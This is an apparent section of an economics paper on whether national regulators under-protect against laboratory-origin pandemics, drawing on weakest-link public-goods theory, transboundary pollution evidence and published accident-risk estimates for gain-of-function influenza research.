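Defence against asteroids is a purer example. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to deflect an asteroid that threatened human extinction, even if no other country helped. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, objects that the world may still get too little of such goods, because every capable country would prefer another to pay. That objection applies less to laboratory safety, because the host country can't rely on another country to install filters in its laboratories.

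Laboratories also differ in this respect from the groups that Olson had in mind. In a military alliance, a large member can make up for a small one's weak defences. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that larger members pay more than their proportional share, and found support for this in data from NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser (2015) explains that, other things being equal, a player twice as big benefits twice as much from each unit of the common good, so the biggest has the strongest reason to contribute. But the United States cannot make a Dutch laboratory safe by spending more on American ones. The incentive to make a laboratory safe depends on the share of harm that falls on its host country, and that country may be very small.

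### The worst laboratory

Economists have a separate theory for goods that depend on whoever contributes least. Jack Hirshleifer introduced it with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a section of the sea wall. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the story: when the sea rises above the lowest section, it floods the whole island, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the rule as

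X = min(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ)

where X is the protection that everyone receives and each x is one person's contribution.

Containing dangerous pathogens resembles this, because a pandemic needs only one escape. If nine laboratories in nine countries each have a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and a tenth in another country has the Dutch risk from the earlier example, 500 in a million, the total risk is about 509 in a million. Eliminating the risk at the nine safer laboratories would lower the total by less than 2 per cent, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would lower it by 98 per cent.

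Containment only partly resembles the wall on Anarchia, where raising a section above the height of the lowest one achieves nothing. The risks from separate laboratories add up, so an improvement at any of them helps a little. Containment is probably one of the intermediate cases Hirshleifer allowed for, in which the smallest contributions count most but the others still count for something.

The distinction matters because theorists are fairly optimistic about pure weakest-link goods. An islander who tries to free-ride by building a low wall floods his own house. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when all members of a group have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best for the group. Each is willing to match the others, so nobody has to provide a benefit that goes mostly to someone else. In the experiments in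 Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule.

None of this helps much with laboratories. If ten identical countries each had one laboratory, each would bear a tenth of the harm from its own accidents, and each would accept ten times the ideal risk on the exponential curve. Matching doesn't fix this, because a country benefits from its own safety spending whatever the others do, but still gets only a tenth of the total benefit. Varian also shows that when members differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. That result does apply to laboratories, where the member would be a host country with a small share of the harm or high safety costs.

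Brooks also objects to the island story on the grounds that a nervous islander could build a wall around his own land. A country could similarly close its borders or stockpile vaccines. In Brooks's example, two islanders who protect themselves separately build five lengths of wall, when four would have protected the whole island. Protection at the source is likely to be cheaper for countries too, and by a much larger margin, because one laboratory's filters cost far less than border controls in every country its accident might reach. But a country that can shield itself has less reason to help pay for those filters.

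Disease eradication is the standard real example of a weakest-link good. In Barrett's model in *Global Disease Eradication*, if each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, a country has to vaccinate a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of its people to eliminate the disease. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the fraction is about 83 per cent. The world gets rid of the disease only when every country reaches that level, so a single country can prevent eradication. The last country counts only its own gain from reaching it, and that gain shrinks as other countries succeed, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. Barrett concludes that countries will sometimes need an enforceable agreement, even where eradication is clearly worth its cost to the world.

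The last unsafe laboratory is an easier case in one respect. Its accidents threaten its host just as much after every other laboratory has improved, so the host has as much reason as before to take care. Refusing a permit is harder to fit into either theory. AI Impacts (2016) lists a further type of global public good, "mutual restraint", which countries provide by not doing something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A ban on the most dangerous experiments would be a good of this type.

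Other countries could try to change the host's incentives. Varian finds that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the right penalty for a failure equals the cost it imposes on everyone else, and that it should fall on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For the pandemic in the example, the penalty would be over $9 trillion, more than any country could pay or a court could collect. A shared minimum standard with inspections avoids this problem because it requires action before an accident.

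A small host would lose by accepting such a standard unless other countries compensated it. In the example, moving from the Dutch optimum to the global one would cost the Netherlands about $52 million a year, after counting its own gain in safety, and would save everyone else about $5 billion. Compensating the Netherlands would take about 1 per cent of what the other countries saved, but each would prefer that the others paid. The campaign against smallpox had this problem even though, by Barrett's estimate, its benefits were about 90 times its costs. In its first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

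## Do governments discount harm beyond their borders?

The regulator in those calculations gave no weight to anyone abroad. Laboratory pandemics are far too rare to show whether real governments come close to that. Pollution provides better evidence because it crosses borders every day and governments measure it. If governments discount foreign harm, rivers should be dirtier just before they leave a country, and governments should work harder to reduce pollutants that land mostly on their own soil.

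### Rivers at the border

Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, used measurements from a United Nations monitoring network to compare pollution in rivers that cross national borders with pollution in those that stay inside one country. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, describes the network's data on one common measure, the oxygen that bacteria use up as they break down organic waste, much of it sewage. Laboratories measure this oxygen use by standard procedures, and the pollution lasts long enough in the water to affect a neighbouring country. Of the 291 stations that reported the measure, 96 were on rivers that crossed or formed a border.

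Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, summarise Sigman's main result as 40 per cent more pollution where rivers leave a country. But *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* reports that the estimates are sensitive to country effects, a statistical adjustment for each country's normal level of pollution. Without the adjustment, a country that shares many rivers and has dirty water for some unrelated reason can create the appearance of free riding. The adjustment compares rivers within the same country, which is fairer but leaves less variation to work with. Governments also choose what to report, and an upstream country has a motive to report its cleaner water, which would hide part of the effect.

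Olmstead and Sigman (2014), in *Damming the Commons*, avoided the reporting problem by counting dams, which a government can't easily hide. A dam can take water from the countries downstream, trap sediment and block fish, so a government that ignored its neighbours would approve more of them. Olmstead and Sigman divided 381 river basins into smaller areas and mapped 4,594 dams. Areas with a foreign country somewhere downstream had about 27 per cent more dams than areas without one, after adjustments for country, river basin, slope, population and several other factors. A different statistical model gave more than twice as many. Before adjustment, however, areas upstream of a border had fewer dams on average, so the finding depends on the adjustments. The estimate also shrinks and loses statistical significance if one drops the areas that straddle a border, although that removes about 30 per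 cent of the sample.

Similar gaps appear at borders inside countries. Grant and Langpap studied American rivers within 50 river miles of the point where they leave a state. Water quality there was 3.5 per cent worse than further upstream, oversight of polluting firms was 38 per cent weaker, and conservation programmes did 9 per cent less. State officials answer to the voters of their own state, and indifference to foreigners cannot explain the gap because the people downstream are also Americans. Olmstead and Sigman cite a study of American pulp and paper mills that comes closer to testing the home share itself. Mills seemed to discharge more where a larger share of the benefit from cleaning up would go to people in other states. Grant and Langpap also cite research which found that pollution at China's provincial borders fell once upstream officials became more accountable for it.

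The river studies support the premise that governments undercount foreign harm, but the effects look modest compared with what complete indifference would produce. A government that cared only about its own citizens would have almost no reason to clean a river just above the border, yet the estimated excess pollution is only about 40 per cent. Concern for neighbours, treaties, or national sewage standards that also cover rivers flowing abroad may each explain some of the restraint. Laboratory safety rules could work like those sewage standards, since the filters that protect local staff and residents also protect foreigners.

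Trade seems to do little to reduce the pollution that countries send across their borders. Sigman found that outside the European Union, doubling the trade between two countries that share a river was associated with about 10 per cent less pollution downstream of the border, and even this result was not very robust.

### Sulphur and nitrogen over Europe

Air pollution resembles a pandemic more closely than river pollution does, because some of it falls on the country that emits it. In 1985 Belgium emitted 226,000 tonnes of sulphur. About 42,800 tonnes fell in Belgium, 24,700 in West Germany and 23,800 in France, and a third of the total fell outside the region that the monitoring network covered. Belgium therefore received about 19 per cent of its own pollution, at least by weight.

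Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, studied how much 25 European countries cut their emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides in the 1980s. Both pollutants cause acid rain, but nitrogen oxides stay in the air longer, so less of the pollution falls on the country that emits it. The treaties were stricter on sulphur, as we would expect if governments discount harm beyond their borders. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 committed its members to cut sulphur by 30 per cent from the 1980 level, while the Sofia Protocol of 1988 only required its members to bring nitrogen oxides back to the 1987 level. At least seven countries had already cut their sulphur by more than 30 per cent before the Helsinki treaty.

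A 1994 working-paper version relates 26 countries' voluntary cuts, meaning those beyond what a treaty required, to each country's income, its political freedom, the share of its emissions that fell at home, and the cuts by other countries that had already cleaned its air. Countries that received a larger share of their own sulphur did cut more, but the result was only marginally significant, as expected with so few countries and up to eight explanatory variables. For nitrogen oxides, the home share had no clear effect, and the model as a whole fitted badly.

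The clearest finding was that countries cut emissions less when their neighbours cut more, especially for nitrogen oxides. Economists interpret this as free riding. It is weaker evidence of indifference to foreigners, since a government that cared about everyone might also cut a little less once the air was cleaner.

Murdoch and colleagues partly favour another explanation for the contrast between the two pollutants. In 1980 power stations produced nearly half of Europe's sulphur emissions, and governments controlled many of those stations. More than half of the nitrogen oxides came from vehicles, whose millions of owners are much harder to regulate. So countries may have cut sulphur more than nitrogen oxides because it was easier, and the home share may have had little effect. Pathogen laboratories are more like power stations than cars, since they are few and governments can usually find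 them.

### What official accounts count

Governments also choose whether to count foreign harm when they assess regulations. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge rules on cars, power stations and appliances. It has been calculated both for the whole world and for the United States alone.

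When the Obama administration estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, it counted harm worldwide. In 2017 the first Trump administration switched to counting only harm inside the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the two approaches in 2020 using the same discount rate, the rate at which analysts shrink future losses. It found that the worldwide estimate was about $50 a tonne and the domestic one about $7. An analyst using the domestic figure was therefore counting only harm at home, which was about 14 per cent of the total.

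That share is uncertain. In 2010 the officials who produced the first government-wide figure suggested that 7 to 23 per cent of the damage would be American. The low end came from a climate model. The high end was roughly the American share of world income, which assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its income. The home share of a pandemic's harm similarly depends on how it is measured.

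The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage in 2021, at $51 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised its central estimate to $190. The 2023 increase came from newer models and a lower discount rate, so it isn't evidence of how officials weighed harm to foreigners.

Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's general guidance to agencies on analysing the effects of regulations. The 2003 version directed agencies to focus on benefits and costs to Americans, and to report separately any effects abroad that they chose to evaluate. Agencies rarely chose to evaluate them. Dana (2010) found in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* that American cost-benefit analysis did not address physical or economic effects abroad, except in a proposed 2009 rule on vehicle emissions.

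In November 2023 the budget office revised the circular to let agencies include effects on foreigners abroad in their main analysis if any one of several conditions held. For example, agencies could count these effects if they were a good guide to harm that would eventually affect Americans, or if counting them might encourage other governments to act. Most of the conditions were based on American interests, so even this more generous version did not require agencies to value foreign lives for their own sake.

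The 2023 text lasted just over a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which restored the instruction to focus on Americans. In May 2025 the office told agencies to stop putting a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law required it. This removed domestic as well as foreign damage from most analyses, so indifference to foreigners cannot fully explain the decision.

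Courts have not settled the matter. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the Department of Energy to count worldwide climate benefits in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down a rule on methane, partly because the government had counted only domestic damage.

This is the most direct evidence that a government undercounts foreign harm, because officials put the omission in writing. But it comes from one country, which reversed its policy several times in under a decade even though the share of climate damage falling within its borders hardly changed. Circular A-4 also applies to regulations, whereas American officials have mostly made their rules on enhanced pathogens conditions of research grants, which do not normally need this kind of analysis.

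### How much weight voters give to foreign lives

A government might ignore foreigners even though its citizens care about them. Dana used internet surveys to test whether Americans care about foreigners. Each person read about one endangered city and chose how much to give to a reputable charity. In the heat-wave version, which 406 people completed, several thousand residents would probably die without help. In the flood version, which 274 people completed, the residents could leave but the historic city would be lost. The city was in the United States for some respondents and in Europe, Asia, Africa or Latin America for others (the flood survey left out Latin America).

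People offered slightly more for American cities on average, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the heat-wave survey, Latin America was the only region for which people offered significantly less than for the United States. Dana concluded that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly equally.

That conclusion is probably too generous. Respondents chose among brackets such as $1 to $10 and $10 to $50, which Dana converted to a scale from 1 to 7. The gap for Latin America was 0.77 of a step, which could mean a fourfold difference in money, because the midpoint of the second of those brackets is several times that of the first. The donations were also hypothetical, and nearly 90 per cent of respondents were white. Dana's much more cautious bound is that respondents valued an American life or city at no more than 50 times a foreign one. He also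 cites an estimate based on actual foreign aid spending, which implies that American taxpayers value a foreign life at one eighth of an American one.

Even these low weights would matter a great deal for pandemics, because most of the victims would be foreign. Let w be the weight that a regulator gives to a death abroad, relative to one at home. The share of the total harm that it counts is then

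s + w(1 − s)

which equals s when w is 0, and 1 when w is 1. For the United States, with 4 per cent of the harm, a weight of one eighth raises the counted share from 4 to 16 per cent. Foreign deaths would then make up three quarters of what the regulator counted. For the earlier laboratory example, with the exponential risk curve, the table gives the yearly chance of a pandemic, in millionths, that each regulator would accept.

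| Weight on a foreign death | United States (s = 4%) | Netherlands (s = 0.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 500 |
| 1/50 | 17 | 46 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A little concern for foreigners changes the Dutch decision far more than the American one. If both regulators give harm to foreigners one eighth the weight of harm at home, they accept almost the same risk, even though the United States bears twenty times the Dutch share of the harm. The pessimistic prediction for small countries therefore holds only if their governments give almost no weight to harm abroad.

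### Counting foreigners out of self-interest

The economist Danny Bressler has argued that a government should count worldwide effects even if it cares only about its own people. He was responding to Shulman and Thornley, who had counted mainly the direct benefits to Americans of preventing catastrophes, and he drew on the draft of the 2023 circular. If the United States regulates on the basis of worldwide harm, other governments may do the same or keep up their existing efforts, and Americans then benefit from safer laboratories abroad. Bressler adds that a pandemic would hurt Americans by disrupting trade and causing instability even if it killed only foreigners.

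The laboratory example gives a rough idea of how many countries would have to imitate the leader for the argument to hold. Adopting the standard that is best for the world costs a country that bears 4 per cent of the harm about $23 million a year. Each country with an identical laboratory and the same share of the harm that follows suit saves the leader's citizens $9.6 million a year. The leader therefore comes out ahead only if at least three such countries adopt the standard because it did.

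A leader would gain much more if a small host country followed it. If the Netherlands moved from its own preferred standard to the best one for the world, a leader that bears 4 per cent of the harm would gain about $200 million a year, nearly nine times what it had given up. But the Netherlands would lose about $52 million a year by following, and the leader has little to threaten it with, because going back to its lower standard in retaliation would raise expected harm to the Dutch by only about half a million dollars a year. So a small country would need another reason to follow, such as a legal duty, a payment, its reputation or agreement with the aim.

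Carbon accounting provides a little evidence on whether governments copy one another. Canada based its social cost of carbon on the worldwide figures used by the United States, which fits Bressler's argument. Canada kept a worldwide figure after the United States switched to a domestic one in 2017, so it did not count American losses only on condition that the United States counted Canadian ones. Governments may be less willing to copy laboratory safety measures, because rebuilding a laboratory costs much more than copying a number.

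### Laboratory rules in small and large countries

If a country's home share determined how strictly it regulated dangerous research, the smallest states that host such research would have the loosest rules. China would be among the strictest regulators, and Denmark and the Netherlands would be among the most lax. Denmark has about 0.07 per cent of the world's people, so in the laboratory example it would spend nothing on safety. The example uses invented values, but the predicted ranking doesn't depend on them.

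Denmark is an exception. In 2008 its parliament passed a biosecurity law that requires a licence to hold, make, buy or transport certain dangerous biological agents. The law applies to companies and universities, whoever funds the work, and also covers some equipment and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. A national centre issues the licences and inspects the holders, and each holder must have a person responsible for security.

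The main motive for the Danish law was fear of terrorism. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and the law helped Denmark comply. Through a licensing system built to stop theft, the government also learns who holds which pathogens, which should help with safety. But this does not show that Denmark protects against accidents as much as a regulator concerned with the whole world would.

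In the Dutch case, the rule also came from outside the country. Fouchier needed an export licence for his H5N1 paper under European Union rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive knowledge. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

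His institution went to court over the principle, arguing that the rules exempted basic scientific research. A district court sided with the government in 2013, partly because it thought the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set aside that judgement in 2015 on procedural grounds and left the main question open.

The dispute shows that a country with 0.2 per cent of the world's people was willing to restrict its own prominent scientists over a danger that lay mostly abroad. But it is poor evidence about accidents, because the licence governed only what Fouchier could publish. By the time the government asked for it, his team had already made the virus and taken whatever risk there was of an escape.

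China tightened its laboratory rules after the SARS escapes of 2004, when the head of its disease-control agency resigned. That November the government issued national regulations that ranked pathogens by danger, confined work on the worst of them to high-containment laboratories and required official approval for such experiments. If strictness depended on how much of the harm would fall at home, China, with 17 per cent of the world's people, should have been strict all along. Its share of the world's population was practically the same before and after the escapes, so that share cannot explain the timing. The escapes probably changed officials' beliefs about how likely such accidents were. They also embarrassed officials, a year after SARS had killed hundreds of people in China.

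China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, had several causes. Lawmakers were already considering a draft in October 2019, before COVID-19 was identified. A Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and officials were worried about foreign access to Chinese genetic data. In February 2020, at the height of the Wuhan outbreak, Xi Jinping called for faster work on the law and described biosecurity as part of national security. The law covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources and bioterrorism, and it requires organisations to register riskier biotechnology research or get approval for it. This is roughly what one would expect of a government that takes harm at home seriously, but mostly after it has occurred.

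Denmark alone refutes the claim that population share by itself determines strictness, but three countries cannot show that it has no influence. All three are in this comparison because they made well-known rules, and a country that did nothing would have attracted less attention. Denmark and the Netherlands are also rich, and rich countries tend to regulate most hazards more strictly. Their rules came partly from bodies that represent many countries, and one would expect such bodies to give small states more protection than their own losses justify. A law may also be poor evidence of whether anyone has checked the filters. A proper test would compare the actual safety of laboratories across many host countries of similar wealth, including those with no well-known law.

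## Do governments give full weight to pandemic risk at home?

A law like Denmark's shows that a government worries about dangerous pathogens, but not that it gives full weight to the deaths of its own citizens. The argument depends on governments doing so, because a regulator that gives too little weight to deaths at home as well as abroad makes a bigger error than the home share implies. One test is to estimate how many Americans a year of risky laboratory work would kill on average, put a dollar value on those deaths as American agencies do, and compare the total with what the research might be worth. The home share is easy to estimate, at 4.2 per cent for the United States if deaths are proportional to population, but the chance of an accident is much harder.

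### Estimates of the accident risk

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied five numbers to estimate how many people a laboratory working on virulent, transmissible influenza would kill in an average year.

| Input | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
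| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| World population | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Average deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

The infection rate comes from American laboratories registered to hold dangerous pathogens, which reported four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years. The chance of spread comes from simple epidemic models, and the share of people infected comes from past influenza pandemics. The highest death rate is close to the one among known human cases of H5N1, and the lowest is for a greatly weakened strain. Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded their figures (the high column multiplies to about 1.9 million). In a 2015 erratum they corrected an error that had put the top of the range at 1.4 million. The death rate accounts for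 most of the width of the range because it varies by a factor of 60, compared with 12 for the chance of spread.

They called the calculation illustrative and said it could be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They said it could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, while the four infections come only from level 3. A second set of records, from laboratories run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work.

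Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015 that these records describe ordinary laboratories, not his own. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the starting risk at less than one infection for every 70,000 years that one person has access to the pathogens. He then reduced this figure for each precaution at Erasmus Medical Center. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs cut the risk at least tenfold, and he credited vaccination with a further 65 per cent reduction and prompt antiviral treatment with another 80 per cent. Ten people had access to the facility, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

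He also thought an infection would be unlikely to spread. He expected vaccinated and treated workers to shed about a hundredth as much virus, quarantine to cut their contacts from about a hundred people to one or none, and a virus adapted to ferrets to spread at most half as well between humans. Multiplying all his estimates together, he got less than one spreading infection in 33 billion years.

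Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing has happened in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15 per cent, only slightly below the 0.2 per cent they had used. Workers had also caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in several other countries. They called Fouchier's factors of ten and a hundred arbitrary, and estimated that vaccination and treatment would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. Many workers in the American records already had vaccines and drugs to protect them, so Fouchier was partly counting those benefits twice.

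Fouchier also multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as though the safeguards failed independently. He assumed that antiviral treatment and quarantine together reduced the risk by a factor of 500, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they could reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had moved material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was safe. The first laboratory's precautions do not protect people who handle such material in the next one.

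Correcting only for unnoticed exposures would still leave hundreds of millions of years between pandemics, so the critics must be right about several steps. Fouchier must be too, because combining his infection rate with Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers for every later step gives an average toll of about 1 to 1,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) presented Gryphon Scientific's assessment to the American government's biosecurity advisers. Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that an outbreak escapes local control and by the consequences of a global outbreak, so it counted deaths worldwide, not just American ones. The assessment also found that resistance to antiviral drugs would make an influenza pandemic worse only in rich countries, because only they have large stockpiles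 of those drugs. An accident with a resistant strain would therefore put a larger share of the harm on countries like the United States.

Gryphon's main results compared modified strains with natural ones. It found, for example, that a strain that spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Such comparisons help a regulator rank experiments, but to weigh an experiment against its benefits, the regulator needs an absolute probability, and Gryphon thought the accident data too poor to support one.

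Its draft report did include a rough absolute figure, which Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes. If three unreported infections had occurred in a hundred laboratories over twenty years, those laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Most of them worked on seasonal influenza. Klotz, who wanted a ban on making airborne bird flu, applied Gryphon's numbers to a laboratory that handled such a virus with the precautions used for SARS:

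0.15% × 0.03 × 0.4% ≈ 0.18 in a million per laboratory-year

The 0.15 per cent is the assumed yearly chance of an infection in a seasonal influenza laboratory, 0.03 adjusts for the stricter precautions, and 0.4 per cent is the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. If the pandemic killed 90 million people, the average would be about 16 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz thought the true figure could be 50 times higher, because one infected researcher might start a pandemic without causing a separate local outbreak first.

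Much of the gap between Gryphon's estimate and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby comes from this last probability, which is 0.4 per cent in Gryphon's model and between 5 and 60 per cent in theirs. The safety record so far cannot show which estimate is right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) counted 14 institutions worldwide that worked on pandemic influenza strains or on bird flu that could spread between mammals. If all of them had done so for ten years, even the highest estimate, 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, would imply only 0.14 expected pandemics. Fouchier is right that no such laboratory is known to have caused a pandemic, but his critics would also have expected none so far.

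Shulman and Thornley combine two 2025 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to get a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100. That figure includes deliberate attacks, so a regulator cannot use it to judge how dangerous one laboratory is.

### The cost to Americans alone

The table values each American death at 13 million dollars, the figure American agencies have recently used, and leaves out illness and economic losses. For Fouchier's estimate, it assumes that a pandemic would kill 1.6 billion people, a number he would consider far too high.

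| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Average deaths worldwide | Average American deaths | Cost to Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million | 67,000 | $870 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 84 | $1.1 billion |
| Klotz, adjusted upwards | 9 in a million | 820 | 34 | $450 million |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's numbers | 0.18 in a million | 16 | 0.7 | $9 million |
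| Fouchier | under 3 in 100 billion | under 0.05 | under 0.002 | under $26,000 |

A typical NIH grant to a single laboratory is roughly half a million dollars a year. The expected loss to Americans is about 2,000 times that at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and even Klotz's lower figure is 18 times the grant. If Fouchier is right, the loss is too small to affect any funding decision. Under the high estimates, the risk would be intolerable even for a country that suffered only a small share of the deaths. The Netherlands, with 0.2 per cent of them, would lose an average of between 4 and 3,200 people a year from one laboratory.

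A grant is only what the research costs, though, and the benefit could be much larger. By the earlier permit rule, a regulator who counts only its own citizens breaks even when the yearly chance of a pandemic equals the benefit at home divided by the harm at home:

q = bB / (sD)

A pandemic at the mild end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would kill 17 million people worldwide, including about 700,000 Americans, which makes sD about $9 trillion. The break-even chance is then about 1 in a million if a laboratory's work is worth $10 million a year to Americans, and 11 in a million if it is worth $100 million. The work would have to be worth about $900 million a year to justify a chance of 1 in 10,000.

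One laboratory might be able to save that many lives, because natural pandemics kill so many people. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill about 100,000 Americans in an average year. If a year of research prevented one in every 1,200 of those deaths, it would save 84 lives, enough to offset the risk at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. At the top of the range, it would have to prevent two thirds of those pandemic deaths, which no laboratory could plausibly do.

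It is unclear whether the research saves even that many lives. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the research has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there is no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines. Casagrande judged some experiments critical for developing animal models of coronavirus disease, which researchers use to develop treatments, while safer methods could serve some other purposes. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, that scientists should not use a dangerous method when safer ones offer the same benefit.

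Lipsitch and Inglesby add that a funder should compare the risky research with other uses of the money, such as better surveillance or vaccine development. The relevant benefit is then only what the research adds over the best alternative. They also doubt that the research helps health officials predict pandemics. The 2009 influenza virus caused a pandemic despite lacking a mutation that researchers had treated as a warning sign.

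Fouchier's defence also weakens the argument for the experiments' benefits. If ferret-adapted viruses usually spread poorly between people, the experiments are less risky, but they are also a worse guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such strains are dangerous to humans. The accident risk would then fall to a quarter, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier replies that scientists still learn from the ferret work how airborne spread works in general, which could be true even if the work predicts little about any particular virus.

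### Is America spending too little on its own protection?

Shulman and Thornley base their case for more American spending on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent and constant over time, the chance that one of these kills at least five billion people is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

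They then make a cautious calculation for a package of protective measures, including safer laboratories, early detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety.

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. This saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
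4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package is worth buying even if the government gives no weight to foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Under that estimate, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits to Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

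A regulator could object that these probabilities are too speculative to use. Nobody has observed a catastrophe on this scale, and more than half of the total risk comes from AI, where the estimates are most speculative. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction mainly by calling it a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package's benefits to living Americans no longer cover its cost if the reduction is below about 0.08 points, which leaves little margin. American courts can also overturn a regulation as "arbitrary or capricious", and a rule that depended on Ord's numbers would probably be vulnerable.

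An agency that refuses to use an uncertain probability usually ends up acting as though the probability were zero. Farquhar and colleagues prefer explicit estimates, even very uncertain ones, because people can then see what they disagree about. Shulman and Thornley also use history to argue for preventing pandemics. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley report that funding to prevent future pandemics has not increased much since. Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

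This version is much harder for a regulator to dismiss, and it suggests that the government gives too little weight to pandemic deaths at home. However, it mostly concerns natural pandemics. A government could spend too little on detecting new diseases and still be careful about its laboratories.

### Low risk, high value or undercounted deaths

The United States paid for the ferret experiments. Officials may have thought the risk was far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, or that the research was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to Americans. Or they may have given too little weight to American deaths. Only the last explanation contradicts the premise that a regulator fully counts harm at home.

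How hard officials tried to find out the risk is better evidence of which explanation is right than their decision to fund the work, because a careful official who believed Fouchier would have made the same decision as a careless one. The estimates in the table run from under $26,000 to $870 billion per laboratory-year, so a regulator who took harm at home seriously should have spent a good deal to narrow that range. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, NIH awarded Gryphon a $1.1 million contract in March 2015, more than three years after the ferret experiments became public. Gryphon complained in its draft, as quoted by Klotz, that very little data existed on how often people make mistakes in life-science laboratories, so American officials had been funding the work without a basic accident rate.

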